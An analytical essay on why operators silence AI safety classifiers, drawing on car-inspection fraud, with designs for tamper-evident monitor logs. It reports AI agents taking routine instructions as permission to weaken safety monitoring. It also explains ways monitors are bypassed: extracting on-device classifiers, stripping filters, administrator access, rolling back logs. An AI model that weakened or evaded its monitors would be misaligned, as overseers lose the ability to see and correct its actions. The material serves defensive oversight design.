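The judge found that the station and the inspector had clean-plugged all 13 cars, but that the Bureau had not shown they did it intentionally, so revoking their licences would be "unduly punitive". Both received three years of probation, and the inspector also received a short suspension. The Bureau of Automotive Repair decision also describes how an owner who expects to fail can deceive an inspector by installing a different computer in the car, or a different circuit in the existing one, before bringing it in. It is hard to believe that the owners of 13 unrelated cars had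 all done this and ended up with nearly identical data. But it is a reasonable explanation for a single odd result, and it could put an honest inspector under suspicion.

Inspection data also identify the licence used for a test, which may not belong to the person who did it. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Thong Cong Truong* (2025) concerns a San Jose station where investigators in October 2020 found tests running under the licence of a man who wasn't there. Several inspectors' badges lay in the open, and two of their bar codes were stuck to computers. At a station like that, an inspector's name could end up on tests that a colleague ran. Since May 2023 the Bureau has required inspectors to identify themselves with a hand scan, so California can now identify the person performing a test much more reliably than the car supplying the data.

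In San Jose, the Bureau had stronger evidence of intent. At random, its software ends the data collection by asking the inspector to raise the engine speed. This request doesn't affect whether the car passes and exists only to catch fraud. When a petrol engine speeds up, the throttle opens, more air flows in and the pressure in the intake manifold falls. In 14 inspections between November 2022 and February 2023, the engine speed more than doubled while the other three readings stayed flat. A Bureau specialist, who had measured five real cars for comparison, testified that no petrol engine could have produced those data. A recording of a healthy car isn't enough to evade this check, because the simulator has to respond to an unpredictable request. But somebody could still write a simulator that changes all four readings together.

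Investigators had also found simulation software and handwritten instructions for fraudulent tests at the station. The judge concluded that the fraud was intentional, and the Bureau revoked the licences of the owner and two inspectors. There was no evidence that the owner had performed any of the false tests himself, but Bureau staff had warned him repeatedly, and a licence holder in California is responsible for what employees do. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would not have to prove which of the company's administrators had stopped the classifier.

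The case took a long time, and the licences remained in force until 2025. Station staff handed over laptops and other equipment after two visits, and the Bureau returned them both times. It filed its accusation on October 31, 2023, 23 days too late to seek discipline for what it had found on the first visit. The decision doesn't establish whether any of the 14 cars was polluting, and some customers, such as car dealers, may pay for a clean plug just to be sure of the result.

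### Checking the stations at the roadside

California can't tell from a database how many false inspections look normal, so it also tests cars away from the stations. Highway Patrol officers pick cars at random and direct them to an inspection area, where Bureau staff run a shortened version of the test. Drivers may refuse, and a failure has no effect on the car's official status. Just over 35,000 vehicles took part in 2024 and 2025, above the federal minimum of 20,000 per inspection cycle.

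Among petrol cars from model year 2000 onwards, about 14 percent failed at the roadside within a year of their last inspection, after the Bureau adjusted for age. About 7 percent failed at stations. The two rates were close for eight-year-old cars, at about 5 percent on the road and 4 percent at stations. For 25-year-old cars, they were 34 percent on the road and 15 percent at stations.

Federal prosecutors in the OBDNator case cited a similar gap in the 2023 figures as an indication of the effect of undetectable cheating. Fraud would produce this pattern, because owners of old cars are more likely to face repairs that cost more than they want to spend. But old cars also break down more often, and one that passes honestly in March may well have a fault by October.

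The survey gives better evidence about particular stations. Cars last certified by a station whose licence the state later suspended or revoked failed at the roadside more often than cars from stations in good standing. Reviewers at the University of California, Riverside put the difference at 14 percentage points. This suggests that the Bureau is disciplining the right stations. However, the previous report found a difference of only 2 points, and the Bureau cautions that each report compares different stations.

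The Bureau also ranks stations by a "follow-up pass rate", which measures whether the cars they certified pass their next inspection more often than expected. Cars from stations with high scores fail less often at the roadside. The score is one of the standards for STAR certification, which lets a station inspect the cars most likely to fail. STAR stations do 83 percent of all inspections, so the certification is worth having. But it seems to be a very weak indicator of a station's honesty. The Riverside reviewers noticed that STAR stations had an average score of 0.479 and other stations 0.477, and the stations in both disciplinary cases had held STAR certification.

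### How much of the gap is fraud?

If the roadside cars represented the whole fleet, about 1.5 million more cars should have failed their inspections in 2024 and 2025, on top of the 1.3 million that did. The Bureau of Automotive Repair gives several reasons why most or all of those cars can't simply be put down to fraud:

| Difference between the two tests | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
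| Owners get repairs done shortly before an inspection | Makes it too wide |
| Months may pass between the inspection and the roadside test | Makes it too wide |
| Roadside teams work more in regions with high failure rates | Makes it too wide |
| Roadside staff skip visual checks, which 1.27 percent of newer cars fail at stations | Makes it too narrow |
| Close to 40 percent of drivers refuse the roadside test | Makes it too narrow if they suspect a fault |

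The refusals are the most worrying of these. About 12,000 owners declined, and their cars were on average nearly three years older than the cars that took part. The Bureau compared the two groups' inspection histories and concluded that they were similar enough for the refusals not to matter much. That isn't very reassuring, because a driver may refuse after seeing a lit warning lamp, which last year's inspection record wouldn't show. The Riverside reviewers suggested that staff at least look at the lamp when a driver refuses, which would be an easy way to find out whether this happens.

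Repairs before an inspection are the largest adjustment. Many garages offer a free or cheap trial test, and owners who learn that their car would fail can fix it first. The Bureau found that failure rates fall from 10 to 5 percent over the three months before an inspection is due, and estimated from this that about 580,000 cars, or 3 percent of those tested, would have failed without these repairs.

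This calculation assumes that repairs caused the whole decline. Owners who bought a clean plug before the deadline, or who cleared a code and drove until the self-tests had finished, would produce the same decline. The Bureau's figure for repairs may therefore include some of the fraud the Bureau is trying to exclude, but it also leaves out people who fix their cars as soon as the lamp comes on, regardless of the deadline.

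The Bureau attributes another 2 percentage points to unfinished self-tests, differences in age and use, and the choice of regions. It concludes that fraud is "limited to about five percent". The subtraction works only if the original gap was 10 points:

10 − 3 − 2 = 5

But the Bureau's own failure rates differ by 7 or 8 points, depending on whether it uses 14 or 15 percent as the roadside rate. The same deductions leave only 2 or 3 points, and even those would include inspectors' honest mistakes and cars that broke down after a proper inspection. The Bureau plans to study the later breakdowns for its 2028 report.

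A fraud rate of 2 to 5 percent would still be four to ten times the 0.5 percent that the Bureau detected before the indictment. These figures are imprecise, and the true rate could be above 5 percent because the deduction for repairs is uncertain. Even so, the database probably misses more false inspections than it catches.

The roadside failure rate fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2025, while the rate at stations hardly changed. Certificate blocking began shortly before that decline, and most of the revocations came during it, so enforcement probably helped. But California also started checking permanent codes in 2019, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

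### Reporting without a visit

Parts of the inspection programmes in California, Nevada and Oregon now let owners skip the station by fitting a device that reads the car's computer and transmits the results. The state can then see a fault soon after it appears instead of up to two years later. Continuous reporting also makes clearing the codes just before an inspection much less useful, because the car no longer has to pass on a particular day.

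The device reports on whatever it is plugged into, so it can't establish which car the data comes from, and no inspector is present to notice that something is wrong. A false record should be harder to keep up for months than for two minutes, because the mileage and warm-up cycles would have to keep increasing believably. The Bureau of Automotive Repair acknowledges some concern about fraud. California's version is voluntary and open only to government fleets, whose managers presumably have less to gain from cheating than a driver facing a large repair bill.

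Maryland, Ohio, Oregon and the District of Columbia also offer kiosks, where drivers plug in the reader themselves at any hour. Cameras record the tests, but critics worry that drivers will bring a substitute car or a simulator. The performance report suggests kiosks for some areas of California because they are convenient. It also suggests inviting carmakers to join the continuous programme. If the data came over a carmaker's own connection to the vehicle, a driver could no longer cheat just by moving a plug-in device to another car.

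## Which AI monitors do operators control, and why do they switch them off?

California can identify unusual vehicle inspections because cars have similar diagnostic systems. AI monitors on operators' machines have no common design, and many leave no record an outsider could collect. Some also take much more effort to silence than others.

| Monitor | Who controls the machine | How that party can silence the monitor |
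|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on a phone | The phone's owner | A setting, if the app offers one, or tampering with the software |
| Guard model for an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads the model | Not installing it |
| Filter in a downloadable image generator | Anyone who runs the generator | Removing it from the code |
| Driver-attention monitor | The driver | A device that imitates an attentive driver |
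| Classifier on a company's own server | The company | Administrator access |
| Classifier in the developer's cloud | The developer | The customer has to ask the developer |

### Phones, downloaded models and cars

In November 2024 Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that checks images for other apps. Google Messages uses it to blur nude pictures and show a warning. The check runs on the phone, so the picture never has to leave it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) concludes that an attacker can extract the classifier from the phone and manipulate images to get past it, making the protection ineffective.

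Most owners have no reason to go to that trouble, because the warning is for their own benefit. The weakness matters more when someone other than the phone's user wants the monitor, such as parents who insist on it for their teenager.

Researchers have done more to protect developers' intellectual property than to keep monitors working. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacks and defences for on-device AI. Half of the defences addressed theft of intellectual property, the subject of only a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial inputs, which are altered so that the model misjudges them, but the review found no defence papers on these. The general literature on adversarial inputs is large, so the gap is specific to on-device work, but operators have the best opportunity to study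 a classifier when it runs on a device. Huang and colleagues judge the existing defences for phones to be partial and costly, though they note that many published attacks rely on strong assumptions about how an app is set up.

Operators of open-weight models often have no monitor to switch off, because guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard or Mistral's Shieldstral are separate downloads, and the main model runs without one unless the operator adds it. Some image generators have come with a filter included. The code for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator released in 2022, included a checker that blanked out images it classified as sexual, but users could edit the code to remove it. Developers can't tell from download counts how many copies run without a filter.

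Cars that steer and brake for themselves on a motorway still need the driver to watch the road. They monitor this by checking for hands on the wheel or pointing a camera at the driver's face, and they sound a warning if the driver seems to have stopped paying attention. People who find the warnings tiresome have bought gadgets that make the car register hands that aren't there. In June 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered the seller of one of these, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. The order is evidence that a market existed, but doesn't indicate its size. Like the parts that imitate a working exhaust sensor, the gadget leaves the monitor running on a false input. Drivers who fool an exhaust sensor save on a repair, but some evidently fool attention monitors even though doing so also puts their own lives at risk.

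### What a licence asks of a company with its own server

The company in the running example has administrator access to its server, but it has also signed a contract. The disconnected, or air-gapped, version of Google's Gemini models became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google's service terms for this version illustrate what a developer can ask of a customer whose machine it can't see.

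Customers may give access to the software and models only to staff and agents who need it to deploy or maintain the service. They must use security measures such as access logs, and tell Google promptly if anyone else gains access. They may not reverse-engineer the service or extract its components, and they must follow Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Unless Google operates the system for them, they must install each new release within 30 days of hearing about it. Google can suspend or end a customer's use of its models if the customer breaches the security rules.

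Much of this is aimed at thieves, but the terms allow the customer's own administrators to copy and modify the software, and they are the people best placed to stop a classifier. The terms also give the customer sole access to any Google model that it has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). That is reasonable for a bank with confidential records, but it prevents Google from accessing the models that customers have altered. The right to suspend the licence is of little use until Google learns of a breach, which on a disconnected machine will usually require a visit or a report from the customer.

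When the developer or a cloud company runs the filter, it can limit how operators change it. Microsoft lets every customer of its cloud service adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. The same rules apply to changes to abuse monitoring, the separate system that looks for misuse.

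In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a post on a Microsoft forum, nonplasmic (2025) wrote that the content filters were too strict and caused constant problems, and that Microsoft had refused a request to remove them completely. One forum post can't show how common this is, but an administrator with the same complaint about a classifier on the company's own server could switch it off without asking a vendor.

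### Who runs the classifiers for the Pentagon?

Four AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed contracts with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes, which became the basis for tools on the military's classified networks. Their public accounts of who controls the safeguards on those tools differ considerably.

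OpenAI says it runs its safeguards in the cloud and keeps full discretion over them. Employees with security clearances are also involved in the work, and the company could end the contract if the government broke its terms. Google has reportedly accepted less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google could not veto particular uses. A customer with such an agreement doesn't need to tamper with a classifier, because it can ask the company to loosen it.

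Anthropic argued in a court filing that it has no visibility into a deployed model, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its model Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software platforms and cloud services that hosted it, according to Fortune (2026).

Claude was also running in a cloud, but the cloud belonged to someone else. A promise to keep a model in the cloud therefore provides very little assurance. A verifier needs to know who has the administrator password to the machine that hosts the classifier, and whether the developer can see that the classifier is running.

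OpenAI had reason to stress its control, because it was answering critics who thought it had given the military too much freedom. Anthropic was disputing the Pentagon's claim that it interfered too much in military operations, so it had reason to stress its lack of control. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two arrangements differ, but outsiders can't inspect a classified network to check.

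OpenAI also refuses to put models on edge devices. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, so supplying models only through the cloud rules out this use. If that is right, the limit holds even if every classifier fails. It wouldn't help prevent surveillance, the other use that most worried the company's critics, because data centres are well suited to analysing records about people.

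### Why not keep every model in the cloud?

Customers have good reasons to run AI themselves, even though a monitor is much safer on the developer's machine. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list privacy, speed and bandwidth, and note that rules in fields such as health care and finance often limit what data may leave the premises. A phone or a drone may also have to work without a connection. In a Google post about its on-premises service, the chief executive of Samsung SDS says that running Gemini locally lets the company analyse factory data without the delay of a cloud service and keep control of its intellectual property. This is a testimonial in an advertisement, but the reasons are believable.

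Small devices can't run the largest models, and customers who run AI on their own hardware take on maintenance that a cloud company would otherwise do. As long as the strongest models need a data centre, operators without one can't run some of the most dangerous capabilities on machines they control. This offers limited protection, because companies can own data centres, and Google already sells Gemini for use in customers' own.

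A developer could run the model on the customer's server and the classifier in the developer's own cloud. Each request would go to the classifier for approval before the model processed it. This would suit a company with a reliable connection and nothing very secret in its requests. Most other operators would lose the benefit of running the model locally. The hospital's data would leave the hospital, the factory would have to wait for a distant computer, and the drone would stop working when it lost its signal. An operator could also still send some requests directly to the model, unless the model itself could run only with a permission that the operator couldn't forge.

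Sending data to a monitor elsewhere also creates a new target for hackers. Oesch and colleagues give the example of Verkada, a security camera company that neglected basic protections such as strong passwords and encryption. In 2021 hackers gained access to 150,000 of its customers' live cameras, along with audio recordings and Wi-Fi credentials. A developer that collected every customer's blocked requests would hold private information that is similarly attractive to hackers. An operator who objects to this collection may be hiding misuse, but may just as well be worried about a similar breach.

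### False alarms

People will switch off a safety system that protects them if it bothers them often enough. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, checked which systems were on in cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. In 2016 it reported that only about a third of the Hondas with a lane-departure warning had it switched on, while almost all of the same cars had the forward collision warning on. A larger check across several makes, published the following year, found lane systems on in 51 percent of cars and front crash prevention on in 93 percent.

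The gap between the two systems suggests that drivers object more to frequent, unnecessary alerts than to monitoring itself. If they disliked being monitored, they would have turned off both. A lane warning sounds whenever a driver drifts over a line, which is often harmless, while a collision warning is rarer and the reason for it is more obvious. How easy each system is to turn off may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

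Hospitals have had the same trouble with much higher stakes. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about bedside monitors whose alarms go off hundreds of times a day. It cited estimates that 85 to 99 percent of alarms needed no action from staff. Overwhelmed nurses and doctors turned the volume down, turned alarms off or set the limits so wide that the alarm was no longer safe. They did this because experience had taught them that the alarm was nearly always wrong, not to evade oversight or save money on a repair. Over three and a half years the Commission had received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents, 80 of which ended in a death. Hospitals report them voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

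Programmers who work with AI agents face a milder version of this problem. A coding agent normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but the user can turn these prompts off. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. At least some of them had apparently switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed, which may be no less careful. With the prompts off, though, a harmful command can run before the user has a chance to reject it.

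A classifier on a company's server is likely to produce mostly false alarms even if it is quite accurate, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The classifier catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. If *h* is the number of harmless requests, *f* the rate at which the classifier wrongly blocks them, *d* the number of dangerous requests and *c* the share it catches, then

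share of blocks that are false = *hf* / (*hf* + *dc*) = (9,990 × 0.01) / (9,990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

The classifier makes about 109 blocks a day, and about 100 of them are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar with others as long as dangerous requests were a small fraction of the total. If each mistake takes someone ten minutes of rewording or asking a colleague for help, the company loses nearly 17 hours of work a day. Like the nurses, the staff also learn to expect false alarms.

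The company can reduce the false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, which its licence may allow, but a higher threshold also lets more dangerous requests through. A manager who raises it a little after each complaint could end up with a classifier that blocks almost nothing, without ever deciding to switch it off.

### Delay and cost

A classifier that checks every request before the model processes it delays every user, including those it never blocks. It also needs its own hardware or a share of the model's. Shieldstral requires a single graphics card, which costs little compared with a server that runs a large model. The burden is serious on a phone or a camera, where the classifier shares limited memory and battery with the main model.

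These costs probably better explain why some operators never install a monitor than why others remove one. A company that stops a classifier already working on its server saves only a little electricity and a short wait. Staff are much more likely to complain about losing ten minutes to a wrong answer than about waiting an extra fraction of a second for a right one. The exception is a system that has to react immediately. A robot on a production line may not have time for a second model to check each action, so its operator may understandably remove the check.

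### Uses that the operator wants and the monitor blocks

Some operators object to a monitor because it works. Because of lawsuits, the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies on this issue are unusually well documented. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract document the government released contains a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

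Whether OpenAI agreed to this clause is in dispute. The clause appears in a version of the contract labelled P00003, and a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that label. OpenAI says the released text was an earlier draft, and that the Department removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation while the Department looked into it. The evidence is good enough to show that the Pentagon wanted the clause, which is what matters for motive, but not that the final contract included it.

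Anthropic said publicly that the Pentagon would only contract with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the company, officials threatened to label it a supply-chain risk and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label.

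In May 2026 the Department expanded its work on classified networks with eight companies, not including Anthropic (DefenseScoop, 2026). A federal judge ruled in August that the "supply chain risk" label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September a senior Pentagon official said the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

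The Pentagon holds that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations go ahead. Even if that is right, a customer this powerful can get around a monitor without tampering with it, by demanding a model without the safeguard and penalising a developer that refuses. Most companies that license a model have far less leverage, so if they want a blocked use badly enough, they have to find another supplier or silence the monitor.

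Developers already loosen safeguards for some customers by agreement. In June 2025 Anthropic said its custom models for national security agencies refuse less often when they handle classified material, according to The Washington Times (2025). The model itself has learned when to refuse, but Anthropic also offers security professionals who pass its checks a version with less restrictive blocking classifiers.

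Programmes like this exist because some false alarms can't be fixed by reading the request more carefully. An analyst taking apart malware during an attack may type the same words as a criminal who wants to improve it. A classifier that receives only the text must block both or allow both, so separating them requires information about who is asking. Giving verified defenders a looser classifier removes a motive for silencing it, provided the company can't pass the looser version on to everyone else.

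### Which operators would a better monitor win over?

The daily benefit of silencing a classifier has two main parts:

benefit = *F* × *k* + *W* × *v*

*F* is the number of harmless requests the classifier wrongly blocks, and *k* is the loss from each mistake. *W* is the number of dangerous requests it correctly blocks but the operator wants answered, and *v* is what each of those answers is worth to the operator. Delay and running costs would add a smaller amount.

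A more accurate classifier makes *F* smaller. In the earlier example, cutting the rate of wrongful blocks from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce them from about 100 a day to 10, and the lost time from nearly 17 hours to less than two. If a company's staff never want anything dangerous, *W* is zero, so this removes about nine-tenths of the company's motive to stop the classifier. The company would then gain little by stopping it and could lose its licence. Slightly more than half of the remaining blocks would still be wrongful, so staff wouldn't trust the classifier completely, but it would block them far less often.

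Greater accuracy can give an operator that wants the blocked answers more reason to remove the monitor. For such an operator, a classifier that catches 99 percent of dangerous requests instead of 90 percent increases *W*. No improvement in accuracy would persuade a fraudster who rents out a model for writing scam messages, or a gang with a stolen copy, to keep the monitor on. The Pentagon's case is different because it would dispute that the blocked requests are dangerous at all. It would count the developer's correct blocks as false alarms, and a better classifier can't resolve a disagreement about what to block.

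The two groups of operators need different remedies. For operators frustrated by a monitor's mistakes, developers can do a lot by reducing false alarms, handling complaints quickly and offering a legitimate way to override the monitor when it is wrong. Similar measures would not help with a driver whose catalyst is broken, because the car's diagnostics are usually right and the repair costs money. Operators who want the blocked answer are in a similar position to that driver. For them, a developer needs tamper resistance or a way to check from outside that the classifier is running, such as attestation.

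The size of each group is hard to estimate. Many ordinary, well-meaning people silence lane warnings, hospital alarms and permission prompts, but in each case the system let them do so openly and they faced no punishment. Stopping a classifier in breach of a licence is more serious, so the share of companies that would do it because of false alarms alone is probably much smaller than the share of drivers who turn off a lane warning.

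An AI agent working for the operator may also silence a monitor while doing another task, without any person intending it. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. If the operator lets an agent administer its server, the agent has the same access to the classifier and its log as the human administrator.

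## How can a monitor keep a record that the operator cannot quietly erase?

The administrator of the company's server can change almost anything on it. In the simplest design, the classifier adds a line to a text file every time it blocks a request, giving the time, the type of danger and the score. If the administrator deletes a line, the log looks exactly as it would if that request had never been blocked.

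Cryptography can't stop an operator from erasing a monitor's log; it can only ensure that somebody who checks the log later will notice. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper that later designs build on, Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing erasure takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a printer or a write-once disc.

### Chaining the entries

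A hash function turns any text into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, which *NovaFabric* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, traces back to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

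*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose the classifier blocks four requests in a day, at 09:14, 10:02, 10:03 and 15:40. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the time written as a number, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | 31 × 0 + 914 = 914 | 914 |
| 10:02 | 31 × 914 + 1002 = 29,336 | 336 |
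| 10:03 | 31 × 336 + 1003 = 11,419 | 419 |
| 15:40 | 31 × 419 + 1540 = 14,529 | 529 |

If the company deletes the 10:03 entry, a verifier who recalculates the last hash from the remaining entries gets 31 × 336 + 1540 = 11,956, whose last three digits are 956. The hash in the log is 529, so something is missing. With the toy function, the company could easily adjust another entry to get back to 529, but with SHA-256 it could not.

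However, it is much simpler for the company to use the public hash function to replace 529 with 956 and present a flawless log of three entries. Removing the latest entry takes no calculation, because the first three entries and their hashes already form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a system for screening AI-assisted genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in the system's current release, where one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without administrator access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

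A hash chain alone offers almost no protection against the company. But it is a useful foundation, because one short number represents the entire log, and that number is easy to protect or give to somebody else.

### Keys that the server destroys

The classifier can also attach a tag to each entry, computed with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can produce a valid entry. The difficulty is that the key is on the server, where an administrator can find it. Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by changing the key after every entry. If *A*ⱼ is the key for entry *j* and MAC is the function that computes the tag, then

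tagⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ)

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

The server overwrites the old key as soon as it has computed the new one. Hash functions can't be reversed, so *A*ⱼ₊₁ doesn't help anyone recover *A*ⱼ. This property is called forward security. The verifier keeps a copy of the first key, *A*₀, in a safe place, computes all the later keys from it and checks every tag.

Someone who takes over the server after the 500th entry finds only the key for the 501st. They can invent entries from then on but can't rewrite the first 500. If they delete the last 20, the remaining 480 still form a valid log, but they can't add a 481st because its key no longer exists, so the verifier will detect the deletion at the next contact.

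Later systems have sometimes lost this protection through careless storage. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes one that kept its old tags in readable form next to the log, so an attacker could remove recent entries and replace the current tag with an old one. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts its stored tags. It also loses almost no entries under heavy load, when other loggers lost between 31 and 98 percent. Those tests involved recording huge numbers of events inside an operating system. A classifier that blocks about 109 requests a day, as in the earlier example, would not strain a logger like this, so a company could hardly blame missing entries on overload.

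Forward security assumes that the server was honest when it wrote the entries. *Interesting bit of a quote*, a post by Travis H. (2006) to a cryptography mailing list, quotes an email in which Kelsey makes the same point. The company has had administrator access since the first day, so it could copy *A*₀ before the server overwrites it, or recover an old key from a backup. Forward security therefore constrains a company that ran the software as intended until it regretted an entry, but not one that planned ahead. It also constrains an intruder, or an AI agent that gains administrator access partway through its work. Constraining the company from the start requires keeping the keys inside hardware that its own administrators can't read.

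### A counter that can't go backwards

Hardware that protects the keys doesn't necessarily protect the log, which usually sits on an ordinary disk. The company could restore yesterday's copy of the disk, and every entry and tag on it would be genuine. Detecting such a rollback requires something on the machine that an administrator can't restore to an earlier state.

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or an equivalent built into the processor. *NV Indexes*, part of a guide to these modules by Arthur, Challener and Goldman, explains that they can hold counters that only increase. An attacker gains nothing by deleting a counter and creating a new one, because the new counter starts from the highest value any counter on the module has reached. If the classifier raises the counter for each entry and writes the value into the log, an older copy of the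 log that ends at 430 won't match a module that reads 442. The module can also store the latest hash in a register that accepts a new value only by hashing it together with the old one. If the module signs its readings, the company can't simply make up a number.

Counters are limited by size, speed and wear. Microchip's *Counter Command*, the documentation for one security chip, gives a maximum count of 2,097,151. A server that counted each of its 10,000 daily requests would reach this in 210 days, but if it counted only its 109 daily blocks, the counter would last more than 50 years. TPM counters go far higher, but their memory wears out, so a module may reject frequent writes.

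The classifier could run in a confidential virtual machine, whose encrypted memory the server's administrators can't read, but Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-Store* that these machines have no local counter of this kind. Using one from SGX, an older Intel technology, takes 60 to 250 milliseconds per update, and the counter wears out within days. *CVM-Store* instead uses a counter run by a trusted outside party and updates it in batches, so a rollback can remove only what was written since the last batch. Batching matters for a busy database, but the classifier's blocks come several minutes apart, so it can update the counter for each one.

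An ordinary power cut can also look like tampering. *Chimera* (2026), about keeping copies of data consistent across servers, explains why it matters whether a server raises the counter or saves the log entry first. If the server raises the counter and then loses power before saving the entry, the log is one entry short, as it would be after a rollback. If it saves the entry first, an attacker can save several versions under the same number and choose between them later. For a monitor, raising the counter first is better because a missing entry is detectable. A verifier can accept a log that is one entry short after a power cut, but not one that is regularly short.

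The company also has physical access to the server, which is in its own building. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hello Again* that attackers with physical access could defeat the rollback counters in some PCs already on the market.

### Leaving the latest hash with an outsider

A company can't restore an old copy of a record that another organisation holds. Suppose the classifier sends its latest hash and its number of entries to an outside witness every hour. In the toy example, the witness holds "four entries, 529". The company can still rewrite its log to end in 956, but the new version won't match what the witness holds. This works even if the company knows every key on the server, provided the original entry was true and the classifier sent the hash before anyone wanted to change the entry.

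*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety design for robots, notes that the interval between deposits determines how much recent history can disappear unnoticed. It suggests a deposit after every privileged action when the risk is high, but only at the end of each mission for a low-risk simulator. With hourly deposits, the company could remove four or five blocks on an average day. Each deposit is only a few dozen bytes, so closing even that gap would require little extra data.

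Schneier and Kelsey say that if a fast and reliable connection is always available, the machine should send each entry to a trusted computer as it is written. The company would object that this exposes confidential information. Depositing only a hash of the entries avoids most of that problem because the hash alone doesn't reveal the entries' contents.

A witness that holds hashes of the monitor's log shouldn't have a stake in the outcome of a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that Amazon's tool for checking its cloud logs relies on trusting Amazon, so it doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon. The same caution applies to a developer acting as the only witness against its own customer. One alternative is to deposit hashes with several parties. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that an AI agent include its latest hash in every signed request to an outside service,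 so that each service holds a piece of evidence. Ganesan has not yet built the whole design. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines deposit hashes in one another's logs, and several licensees of the same model could do this even if they didn't trust each other.

### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

A verifier has to work through a hash chain one entry at a time. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach estimated that it might take 800 megabytes of chain data to show that a log of 80 million entries contains a particular event. Their prototype, which used a version of a Merkle tree, did it in 3 kilobytes.

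A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. For the four blocks, *e*₁ to *e*₄:

*a* = H(*e*₁), *b* = H(*e*₂), *c* = H(*e*₃), *d* = H(*e*₄)

*p* = H(*a*, *b*), *q* = H(*c*, *d*)

root₄ = H(*p*, *q*)

To prove that the 10:03 block, *e*₃, is in the log, the company gives the verifier that entry along with *d* and *p*. The verifier hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *q*, and combines *p* with *q*. If the result equals the root that the witness holds, the entry is in the log, and the verifier has confirmed this without seeing the other three entries. The company can't pass off a different entry, because it would have to find values that produce the same root.

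A similar proof shows that nobody has altered the old entries as the log has grown. Suppose the classifier makes three more blocks, whose hashes combine into *s*. The new root is

root₇ = H(root₄, *s*)

The company provides *s*, and the verifier combines it with the old root. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Growth from three entries to seven is a bit messier, because three entries don't fill a whole branch, and takes four hashes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, put the maximum for a log of *n* entries at

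⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1

For 80 million entries this is 28 hashes.

At 109 blocks a day, a year's chain has about 40,000 hashes, or 1.3 megabytes, which any laptop can check in moments, so the company doesn't need a tree just to save space. A tree becomes worthwhile if the log covers every request, if one witness follows thousands of servers, or if a verifier needs to check one entry without downloading the rest.

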